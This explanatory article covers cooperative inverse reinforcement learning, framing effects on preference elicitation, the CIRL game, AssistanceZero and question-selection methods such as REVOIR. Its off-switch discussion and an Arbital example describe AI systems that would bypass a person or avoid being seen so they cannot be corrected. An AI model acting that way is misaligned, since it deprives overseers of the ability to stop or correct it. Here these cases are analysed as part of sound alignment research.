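# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the framing of its questions

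## Background: rewards, questions and frames

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward what the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to serve the aims of the people around it. In this game, the machine receives the same reward as the person, so it can do well only by finding out what the person values. It may do so by watching, trying things or asking. Asking is complicated because people's answers shift with how a question is phrased, an effect psychologists had documented for decades before CIRL.

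### Reward functions, and inferring them from behaviour

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. For a traveller who cares only about price, the rule might give each trip 10 points minus one for every 50 euros of fare, so a 100-euro trip gets 8 and a 350-euro trip gets 3. Real reward functions weigh several things at once. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where the task is to book flights from a customer's remarks, the reward function is a list of weights, one for each flight feature, such as price or carrier.

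Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", better than a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). An assistant could learn a policy by recording what the person does and copying it. But if the airline drops the 7:40 flight, the traveller's habit of taking it is useless to the assistant, which could still use her weights on price and comfort to find the next best flight.

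*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. In an interview with Filan for a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, described IRL as planning in reverse. A planner turns a reward function into a sequence of actions, while an IRL program turns the actions into a reward function. Usually more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the 7:40 flight may like the early hour, the fare or the airline, and her bookings alone don't show which.

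Two further flaws in IRL led to the cooperative version. First, a robot that learns from my mornings that I want coffee, and adopts my reward function as its own, will try to drink coffee. The remedy is to fix the robot's objective as *my* reward, so that it makes the coffee for me. The second flaw, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is more basic. IRL assumes that the person does her task as efficiently as possible, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn will explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does. Standard IRL doesn't model this teaching or the robot's questions.

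### Why leave the goal open

The main reason not to give a machine a hand-written reward function is that people tend to write it wrong. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when his food turned to gold. A vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A machine with a fixed goal also has no reason to treat a person's protest as evidence that the goal is mistaken.

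A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let a person stop it, and the benefit can be calculated. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it. Suppose an assistant is about to buy a non-refundable trip. It puts a 60% chance on the trip being worth +10 to the traveller and a 40% chance on −10. Buying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows her the trip first, and she approves good trips and blocks bad ones, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her judgement therefore adds 4 points on average, but it would add nothing if the assistant were already certain of the trip's value to her.

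They also shrink if her judgement is poor. If she makes the wrong call 40% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no better than buying without asking. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. An assistant that is certain, and thinks the person makes any mistakes at all, expects to do better by bypassing her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people have limited rationality, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

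The case for an uncertain machine rests on the person's choices carrying information about what she wants. Framing effects challenge that premise, because if the wording of a question decides her answer, deferring to the answer is worth much less than the arithmetic above suggests. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that building current systems as solutions to an assistance game (the broader name for games of this kind) would not by itself do much about the most serious risks, since the available inference methods could not track uncertainty well enough.

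### One question, one answer, one update

A *query* is a question or set of options that the machine presents to the person to learn the reward function. For example, an assistant makes a query when it asks, "Would you rather have the 100-euro trip with two changes or the 350-euro direct flight?" The machine can learn from the reply only if it has an *answer model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would answer.

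The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*: they tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably the bigger the difference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as a formula in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). Written out in full:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options on offer

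The number β (beta) measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. Psychologists and economists used the formula long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues also derive it. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the formula is the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that fact. A wider margin means a lower β. The formula is still standard, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and pressing an off switch.

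Before the update, the assistant gives a probability of 50% to each of two hypotheses about the traveller. Either she cares only about price, by the rule above, or she cares only about changes, in which case a trip starts at 10 points and loses 2.5 for each change. β is 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Reward of cheap trip (100 euros, two changes) | Reward of direct trip (350 euros) | Chance that she picks the cheap trip |
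|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about price | 8 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Cares about changes | 5 | 10 | 0.08 |

For the first row, exp(0.5 × 8) is about 54.6 and exp(0.5 × 3) about 4.5, and 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 4.5) is 0.92. Only the gap of 5 points matters, which is why the second row is its mirror image although the rewards themselves differ. She picks the cheap trip. Bayes' rule tells the assistant to multiply each prior probability by the chance of that answer under the hypothesis, and then to rescale so that the results add up to one:

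0.5 × 0.92 ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.92

One answer has raised the assistant's probability that she cares about price from 50% to about 92%. A second answer of the same kind would raise it past 99%, and an opposite one would return it to 50%. The size of these changes depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1 the first answer would have raised the probability only to 62%, and with β = 2 it would have made the assistant nearly certain. The assistant does not observe β, so its designer has to assume or estimate a value.

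Current assistants work on the same principle with more elaborate machinery. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user means and revises the weights as messages come in. It does not take the weights directly from the language model's probabilities, which often change with typos and the length of the text. Irrelevant wording can thus distort the machine's interpretation of an answer as well as the answer itself. The users in the study were simulated, each with an intent fixed at the outset. In the flight-recommendation task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the assistant likewise updates its beliefs each round about a preference that the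 designers hold constant, whereas with real people one has to find out whether a preference is constant.

### What can move an answer

The *menu* is the set of options that a query offers, in this case two trips. The formula's denominator sums over the menu. Adding a third trip that the price-minded traveller values as highly as the cheap one lowers her chance of picking the cheap one from 0.92 to 0.48, though she wants it no less. An assistant that uses the formula with the right menu will allow for this. The menu also limits what an answer can reveal. In an illustration by Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two routes for a robot, one across a rug and one around it, and both reach the goal. The robot can learn something about the rug from her choice, but nothing about the goal.

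A *frame* is any feature of a query, such as its wording or the order of its options, that changes neither the options nor the facts about them. Listing the direct flight first is a frame, but lowering its price is not, because the price is a fact about the flight. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give the examples of the order of candidates on a ballot, the option that an online shop has ticked in advance, and a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. They model choice as depending on both the set of alternatives A and the frame f, whereas the noisily rational formula includes A but not f.

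That omission can mislead the assistant. If a hurried traveller always takes the first trip listed, and the assistant happens to list the cheap one first each time, then after two queries the assistant is more than 99% confident that she cares only about price, even though her choices reflect only the order of the list. Frames can also be hard to distinguish from relevant information. A star beside the trip that most customers book may be decoration or useful information, and Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame.

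A preference is *stable* if a person gives the same answer when the question is repeated, reworded or reordered. A vegetarian turns down the beef whether it is first or last on the menu. Many preferences are less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. The experimenters shuffled the layout each time to keep people from recognising a pair, so these changes may reflect both the passage of time and effects of order.

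A person can change her answer and still have a fixed reward function. The noisily rational formula predicts some changes: the price-minded traveller above, asked the same thing twice, would contradict herself about 14% of the time. It also predicts more changes when the options are close, which fits the kidney results. It cannot explain answers that follow the frame, leaning consistently one way when a list is in one order and the other way when the order is reversed.

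A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the idea with three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them and another as they are, while the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic's evidence includes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets:

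- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the first. An assistant that learned from choices and one that learned from prices would get opposite rankings from the same person. Such preferences can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes.

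Answers may also vary because of conflict inside the person. A *sub-agent* is a part of a person's mind modelled as having its own aims, which may clash with those of other parts. One part of the traveller wants to save for a flat, and another wants to arrive rested. A query that opens with the fare may draw its answer from the first part, and one that opens with the arrival time may draw it from the second, so whoever words the query has some influence over which part answers. Sub-agents are a modelling device, and using them doesn't require believing that the mind contains separate agents.

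If the answer depends on how one asks, the machine may have learned a noisy reading of an existing reward function, the view of one sub-agent among several, or a preference that did not exist until the question was asked. The update calculated by hand is the same in all three cases, including the 0.92.

The designers of such a system must set up the game between person and machine, select and word the questions, and keep the machine from choosing questions to produce particular answers. They must then test whether the answers are reliable, separate the person's preferences from bias, and decide what to do when answers conflict.

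## Setting up the game between person and machine

In the flight example the assistant asked one question and revised one pair of probabilities. An assistant in real use also has to decide when to stop asking and book something, and its user may behave differently once she realises that it learns from her. CIRL models the asking, the booking and the user's behaviour as one game in which the user and the assistant share a score.

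### The pieces of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight pieces. For the travel assistant they would be:

- S, the set of states. A state is everything about the world that both players can see, such as the flights on sale and the bookings so far.
- Aᴴ, the person's actions: accepting a trip, refusing it, answering a question, booking for herself.
- Aᴿ, the machine's actions: searching, proposing, asking, booking, waiting.
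- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions. A seat that nobody books today may be gone tomorrow.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. Each member θ (theta) stands for one thing the person might want, for instance a certain weight on price and another on changes.
- R, the reward function, which turns a state, two actions and a θ into a number. Both players receive that number.
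- P₀, the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state according to T.

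The person's policy may use θ and everything that has happened so far, while the machine's policy may use only the states and actions it has seen. The machine's policy does not take rewards as input, so it cannot work out θ from them. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior.

The game has no separate reward for the person's teaching or the machine's questions. If questions annoy the traveller, the designer can give them a negative reward. Asking is worthwhile only when the answer leads to better bookings later, and the traveller has the same reason to spend a minute explaining why she refused a flight.

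### Why the machine needs only a belief

Planning for two players with different information is normally very hard. The machine has to guess the person's goal, the person has to guess what the machine thinks her goal is, the machine has to guess what she believes it thinks, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes this regress. General algorithms for such problems take time that grows doubly exponentially.

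Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper reduces the game to a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a problem in which a single decision-maker makes a sequence of decisions using probabilities because part of the current state is hidden. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that covers every θ, such as "if you care about price, take the cheap trip; if you care about changes, take the direct one." The person looks up her own θ in the rule and acts. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same reward, so the coordinator's best plan yields the best pair.

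The coordinator's hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. With 1,000 world states and two candidate reward functions, there are 2,000 hidden states. The only private fact in CIRL is θ, which the person learns once, at the start. In a general two-player problem, each side keeps collecting private observations, and the coordinator would have to track both growing histories.

In any POMDP, the past matters only through the probabilities it gives to each possible hidden state. Here the machine can see the world state, so all it needs to remember from the past is its current belief about θ.

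The assistant with β = 0.5 put 0.92 on "cares about price" after the traveller picked the cheap trip once. It would reach the same belief if she picked the cheap trip, then the direct one, then the cheap one again. By the corollary, it may treat the two histories alike. That is correct inside the game, because θ never changes and contradictory choices are only noise. But those contradictions are also the evidence that would show an unstable preference, and a machine that keeps only its belief discards them.

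### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the best way to behave in the game differs from the best way to behave alone. A person and a machine make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and the machine starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

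The machine learns nothing more after her move, so its best choice is the one with the highest reward at the average θ under its belief (Theorem 2 of the paper). If that average is m, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) and 50 of each are worth 50. The machine should therefore make 50 of each only when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose first that she acts as if she were alone. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, and one staple and one paperclip are together worth 1. She therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this behaviour and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

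Now let her think ahead to what the machine will do:

- two staples, followed by 90 staples, bring 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- one of each, followed by 50 of each, brings 1 + 50 = 51

The two payoffs are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. She does better with one of each when θ is between that value and, by symmetry, 51/92, or about 0.554.

When θ = 0.47, a person who acts as if alone makes two staples, and the pair earns 92 × 0.53, or about 48.8. If she makes one of each instead, the pair earns 51. Her own move then earns 1 instead of 1.06, a loss of 0.06, but the machine's move earns 50 instead of 47.7, a gain of 2.3. The machine has no reason to change its response either. If it expects her to act as if alone, it infers from one of each that θ = 0.5. If it expects her to teach, it infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so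 it makes 50 of each.

The gain from teaching is small here, since only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the teaching range, and averaged over all values teaching adds roughly 0.27 to a total of 69. Teaching matters more when the task has more parts. In a second simulation, the person steers a robot across a grid with several rewarding areas. The path that earns the most reward goes straight to the richest area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. A teaching path also visits another rewarding area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after watching teaching paths. It learned best when it assumed the person was of intermediate reliability, because a robot that expects perfect choices cannot tell apart the many reward functions that lead to the same perfect path.

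### What the game assumes about the person

The person in the game knows θ before she acts, but a traveller who constructs her preference when asked has no preference to consult beforehand. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends this objection with Isaiah Berlin's claim that some values cannot be measured against one another. If he is right, the true utility function that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. The game can represent uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether she has one, because the machine's probabilities over Θ always add up to one, leaving no probability for the case where no θ fits her.

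θ also stays fixed for the whole game. If the traveller's priorities shift because she has a baby, or because the assistant keeps showing her business class, the definition has no move in which that happens. A designer could widen θ to describe how her wants develop over time, but then she would have to know that in advance too.

The remaining assumption is that the person plays the strategy the machine expects. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two can do if they agree on it before she learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow such an agreement. Fisac and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. A person has a red and a blue button, and the machine can fetch a red or a blue object. If she presses the blue button to get the blue object and the machine reads it that way, both do well. They would do equally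 well with the meanings swapped, as long as both used the same code. Since both codes are equally good solutions to the game, a person and a machine could settle on different ones, and they would then fail every time although they want the same thing.

The game can include framing, because asking a question is one of the machine's actions and the question's wording can be part of that action. However, an optimal person responds only to the state of the world and to what the machine believes, so rewording a question would change her answer only if the change in wording meant something under their shared code. In this game, someone who picks whichever flight is listed first is playing an unexpected strategy.

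### What a wrong answer model costs

To find out what happens when the person is imperfect, one first has to solve the game for such a person. Fisac and colleagues did this with the noisily rational formula, but replaced the immediate reward of an action with the total reward the team can expect after it, including the effect of the action on the machine's belief. The machine then interprets the person's actions with the same formula. Her choice and its interpretation depend on each other, so the solution is a pair in which the two are consistent.

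They tried it on a cooking task with four recipes in which the machine does not know which dish the person wants. With a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time. Under standard IRL, where the person acts as if alone and the machine interprets her actions on that assumption, the figure was 46%. With a very erratic person (β = 1), both methods did badly, at 29% and 24% respectively.

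Such solutions could once be computed only for tiny problems, because the coordinator had to evaluate every rule it might give the person. With four possible actions and four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that step. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each move it has already computed how the machine will respond to each of the person's actions. It can therefore compute what a person with each θ would do and skip the other rules. With three recipes, the computing time fell from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The same method works with any model in which the person's choices depend on how good each action is for her.

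In solutions to the game, the person's actions can teach the machine what she wants. In a version with two dishes, the machine first prepares meat, which both dishes need. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs, while a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but here the machine can infer from it that she does not want soup, whereas making bread would leave the machine unsure.

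Malik and colleagues then paired each of four kinds of simulated person with each of four assumptions made by the machine, in games with three ingredients and four recipes. "Teaches" means the person takes the machine's learning into account, and "noisy" means noisily rational. Each entry is the share of games that ended with the right dish.

| Simulated person | Machine expects a rational teacher | Machine expects a noisy teacher | Machine expects a rational person acting alone | Machine expects a noisy person acting alone |
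|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acts alone, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Acts alone, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

When the person teaches and the machine has the right model of her, they almost always succeed. The worst result, 0.36, comes from a noisy person who acts alone while the machine expects a rational teacher. Giving the machine the right model would raise this only to 0.48, a gain of about 13 points, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from her not teaching. The wrong model does more damage when a machine that expects a noisy person acting alone is paired with a perfect teacher. Together they lose a quarter of the games. Gaps of a few points mean little. A machine with the right model cannot do worse on average than one with the wrong model, yet in the third row it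 scores 0.70 against 0.74.

The human players in that table were computer programs. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with a CIRL machine and an IRL machine on a screen. The CIRL machine was only marginally better across all difficulty levels (p = 0.08), and clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL machine. The experimenters themselves supplied the prior agreement that the theory requires, by telling participants which machine was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Many participants nevertheless said that they behaved much the same with both.

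### AssistanceZero: a larger game and real people

Until recently, assistance games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presented one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan, which is θ. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

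A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training the assistant mostly placed wrong blocks and lost points, and because the shared score also moved with the person's actions, it got little clear signal about what had helped. It settled on doing almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what the other player will do and what each move is worth, and here both depend on the hidden plan. So a neural network with four outputs fills the gap:

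- which actions are worth trying
- how much reward to expect from the current position
- which type of block the plan probably has at each place in the grid
- what the person will probably do next

The assistant plays many games with a simulated person, choosing its moves by search. After each batch, training adjusts the network's outputs to better match the moves the search preferred, the rewards that followed, the actual plan and the person's actual moves. The assistant then plays again with the improved network. The network's guesses about blocks serve as a compressed form of the belief in Theorem 1, giving probabilities for each place in the grid instead of one for each possible house.

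The setup depends on how the person is simulated, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Those that simply pursued reward, including one that approximates noisy rationality, finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. They also predicted people's moves poorly. Models that copied recorded human moves predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, piKL, searches for good moves while staying close to the copied behaviour. The recordings came from five people over 18 sessions. These results count against using the noisily rational formula by default, at least for long tasks with many small actions.

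With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut her actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and saved her four actions. Real participants then built the same house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others like them.

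The experiment shows that one can solve large assistance games, though only for goals that suit the theory. The experimenters assigned the houses, so the builder had no reason to change her goal. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it could not ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, but have not built, a version for chat assistants in which messages are the actions, a written task description is θ, one language model plays the user and another judges the outcome. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions and reduce the incentive to deceive.

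### Guarantees, and what they ask of the person

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its assistant is near the best possible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for a simpler game that the same two players play over many rounds. In each round the person sees her θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

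One can think of the person's actions as buttons and the assistant's policy as a decision about what each button does. A person with a given θ presses the button whose response suits her best, so adding another useful response helps less when the existing ones are already good. Problems with such diminishing returns have efficient approximate solutions, and the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues approach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

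The total shortfall from that 63% grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a new policy, the rate improves to T^(1/2). These bounds describe the long run. With five actions on each side, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is already 25, so the formula, ignoring its logarithm, gives no useful bound until about 390,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may not be tight.

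The proof also changes the game. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original machine does not, and the person follows a prescribed algorithm. Her θ may differ from round to round, which relaxes the 2016 definition, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each new θ in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn. A traveller whose wants take shape in response to the assistant's questions also has a θ that depends on earlier rounds, although she is hardly the worst case the proof considers.

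Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single action can reveal the goal completely. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Goal A requires both new blocks at the side, and goal B requires one at the side and one on top. A person acting alone who wants A always puts the first block at the side. One who wants B starts at the side half the time and on top the other half.

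Suppose the robot begins with a 20% belief in A. If she places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises that belief to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it. She cannot get A whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac show that this happens whenever the initial belief in A is below one third.

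Lazarski and Fisac's remedy adds one round of mutual reasoning. A person who wants B and knows how the robot thinks has a slight reason to start with the top block, because that makes the robot more confident that she wants B. A robot that takes this into account interprets "top" as B and "side" as A, so she can achieve either goal whatever the robot believed at the start. Starting on top doesn't set her back, since someone who wants B can start with either block. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives the best possible pair of strategies in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling has no downside. Their algorithm computes that pair about as fast as if the goal were known. They checked it by calculation, without human subjects.

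The result holds in the limit of a perfectly rational person, but her reason to start on top can be tiny. Starting on top is worth 0.44 points more to her if she thinks the robot responds loosely (β = 1), but only 0.003 more at β = 10. If she wants B but ignores so small a difference and starts at the side, she now gets A. In the example with a 20% belief in A, if that belief matches how often people want A, the face-value robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right with people who teach, but right only 60% of the time with people who act as if alone, so it does better only if more than half of its users teach.

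The method also needs at least as many distinguishable actions as there are goals. Two block placements can distinguish two goals, but the roughly 20,000 moves in the Minecraft game cannot distinguish 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in one step. An assistant there has to gather information over many moves or be able to ask questions.

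## Choosing which question to ask

In theory, an optimal strategy for the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game determines which question an assistant should ask, since the optimal strategies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe include active learning by the machine. Nobody can compute such strategies for a conversation in ordinary language, so designers instead score one question at a time, either by how much the machine is likely to learn from the answer or by how much the answer is likely to improve what the machine does next.

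### Information gain and value of information

*Expected information gain* is the amount by which an answer should reduce the machine's uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −(sum over the hypotheses of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The gain from a query is then

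information gain = H now − average of H after the answer

Each possible answer counts toward the average in proportion to the probability the machine assigns it. In the flight example, the assistant started at 50% for "cares about price" and would move to 92% or 8%, depending on the reply. Either reply would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.39 bits, so asking her to choose between the cheap trip and the direct one gains about 0.61 bits.

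*Value of information* is the amount by which an answer should raise the reward that the machine earns:

value of information = average over answers of (best expected reward after the answer) − best expected reward now

If the assistant books at once, either trip is worth 6.5 points on average. If it asks first and updates its belief, the trip the traveller picks is worth about 7.8 points if it is the cheap one and about 9.5 if it is the direct one. The average is 8.6, so asking adds about 2.1 points.

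Information gain and value of information can rank questions differently. Suppose no airline on the route lets passengers choose their seats. Asking the traveller whether she prefers the window or the aisle could gain a full bit of information, but it wouldn't change the booking, so its value is zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the machine's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis. A machine that maximises information gain therefore acts as if its only task were to become sure which hypothesis is true.

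Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, a question never has a negative expected value, because the machine can always ignore the answer. The proof assumes that answers occur with the probabilities the machine expects. That assumption fails for the hurried traveller who takes whatever trip is listed first, and asking can then leave the assistant worse off than not asking.

Value of information also fixes a flaw in a simpler learner, which adopts the most likely reward function and maximises it. An article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, describes a delivery robot that thinks there is a 60% chance the customer wants a parcel at home and a 40% chance he wants it at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where he is having lunch. If the parcel is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one, a robot that has adopted "home" as its goal expects to score 1 by avoiding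 him and only 0.6 by letting him see it, since he might send it to the office. It would accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to stay out of his sight. A robot whose goal is whatever he turns out to want, including what it may learn on the way, expects 0.6 if it avoids him and 1 if they meet, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to find him.

Questions also have costs. If the designer can state the cost in the same units as the reward, the machine can subtract it from the expected gain in reward. Information gain measured in bits can't be converted to reward units, so *QUIVER* (2026), a system for design problems with several competing objectives, divides by the cost instead. At each step, it asks the user a question or tests a candidate design, whichever has the highest expected gain per unit of cost. This ratio can be used to rank questions but not to decide when to stop, because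 even a nearly useless question has a positive ratio.

### REVOIR

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026, applies value of information to chat assistants. In their question-answering tests, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and proposes five questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the reply a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the hypotheses' weights accordingly, drafts a response, and has the model score it against the hypotheses. The question's value is the weighted average of these scores. REVOIR asks only if this value, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of responding at once.

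The penalty depends on the user's patience. She sets one word budget for reading and another for writing. A message within the budget has no penalty, and beyond that the penalty rises linearly, reaching 1 at twice the budget. If she allows 50 words for writing and a question would take 75 to answer, the penalty is 0.5, half of what a perfect response earns.

A system can also learn by responding if the user can correct its response. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, so a leading weight of 0.6 gives a 40% chance. When corrections are little burden, it often answers first and waits to see whether the user corrects it.

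Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in conversations that end with the assistant's answer.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
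| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Same system using information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Same system using information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Majority vote among 20 reasoning attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model that has seen the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The version that uses information gain keeps asking long after the answers have stopped improving its responses. The differences in score are small, though, and even a model that has seen the right answer scores only 0.619 on this test. The majority vote also scores higher than REVOIR, but it needs two to four times as much text from the model.

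The advantage was larger on ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asks, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

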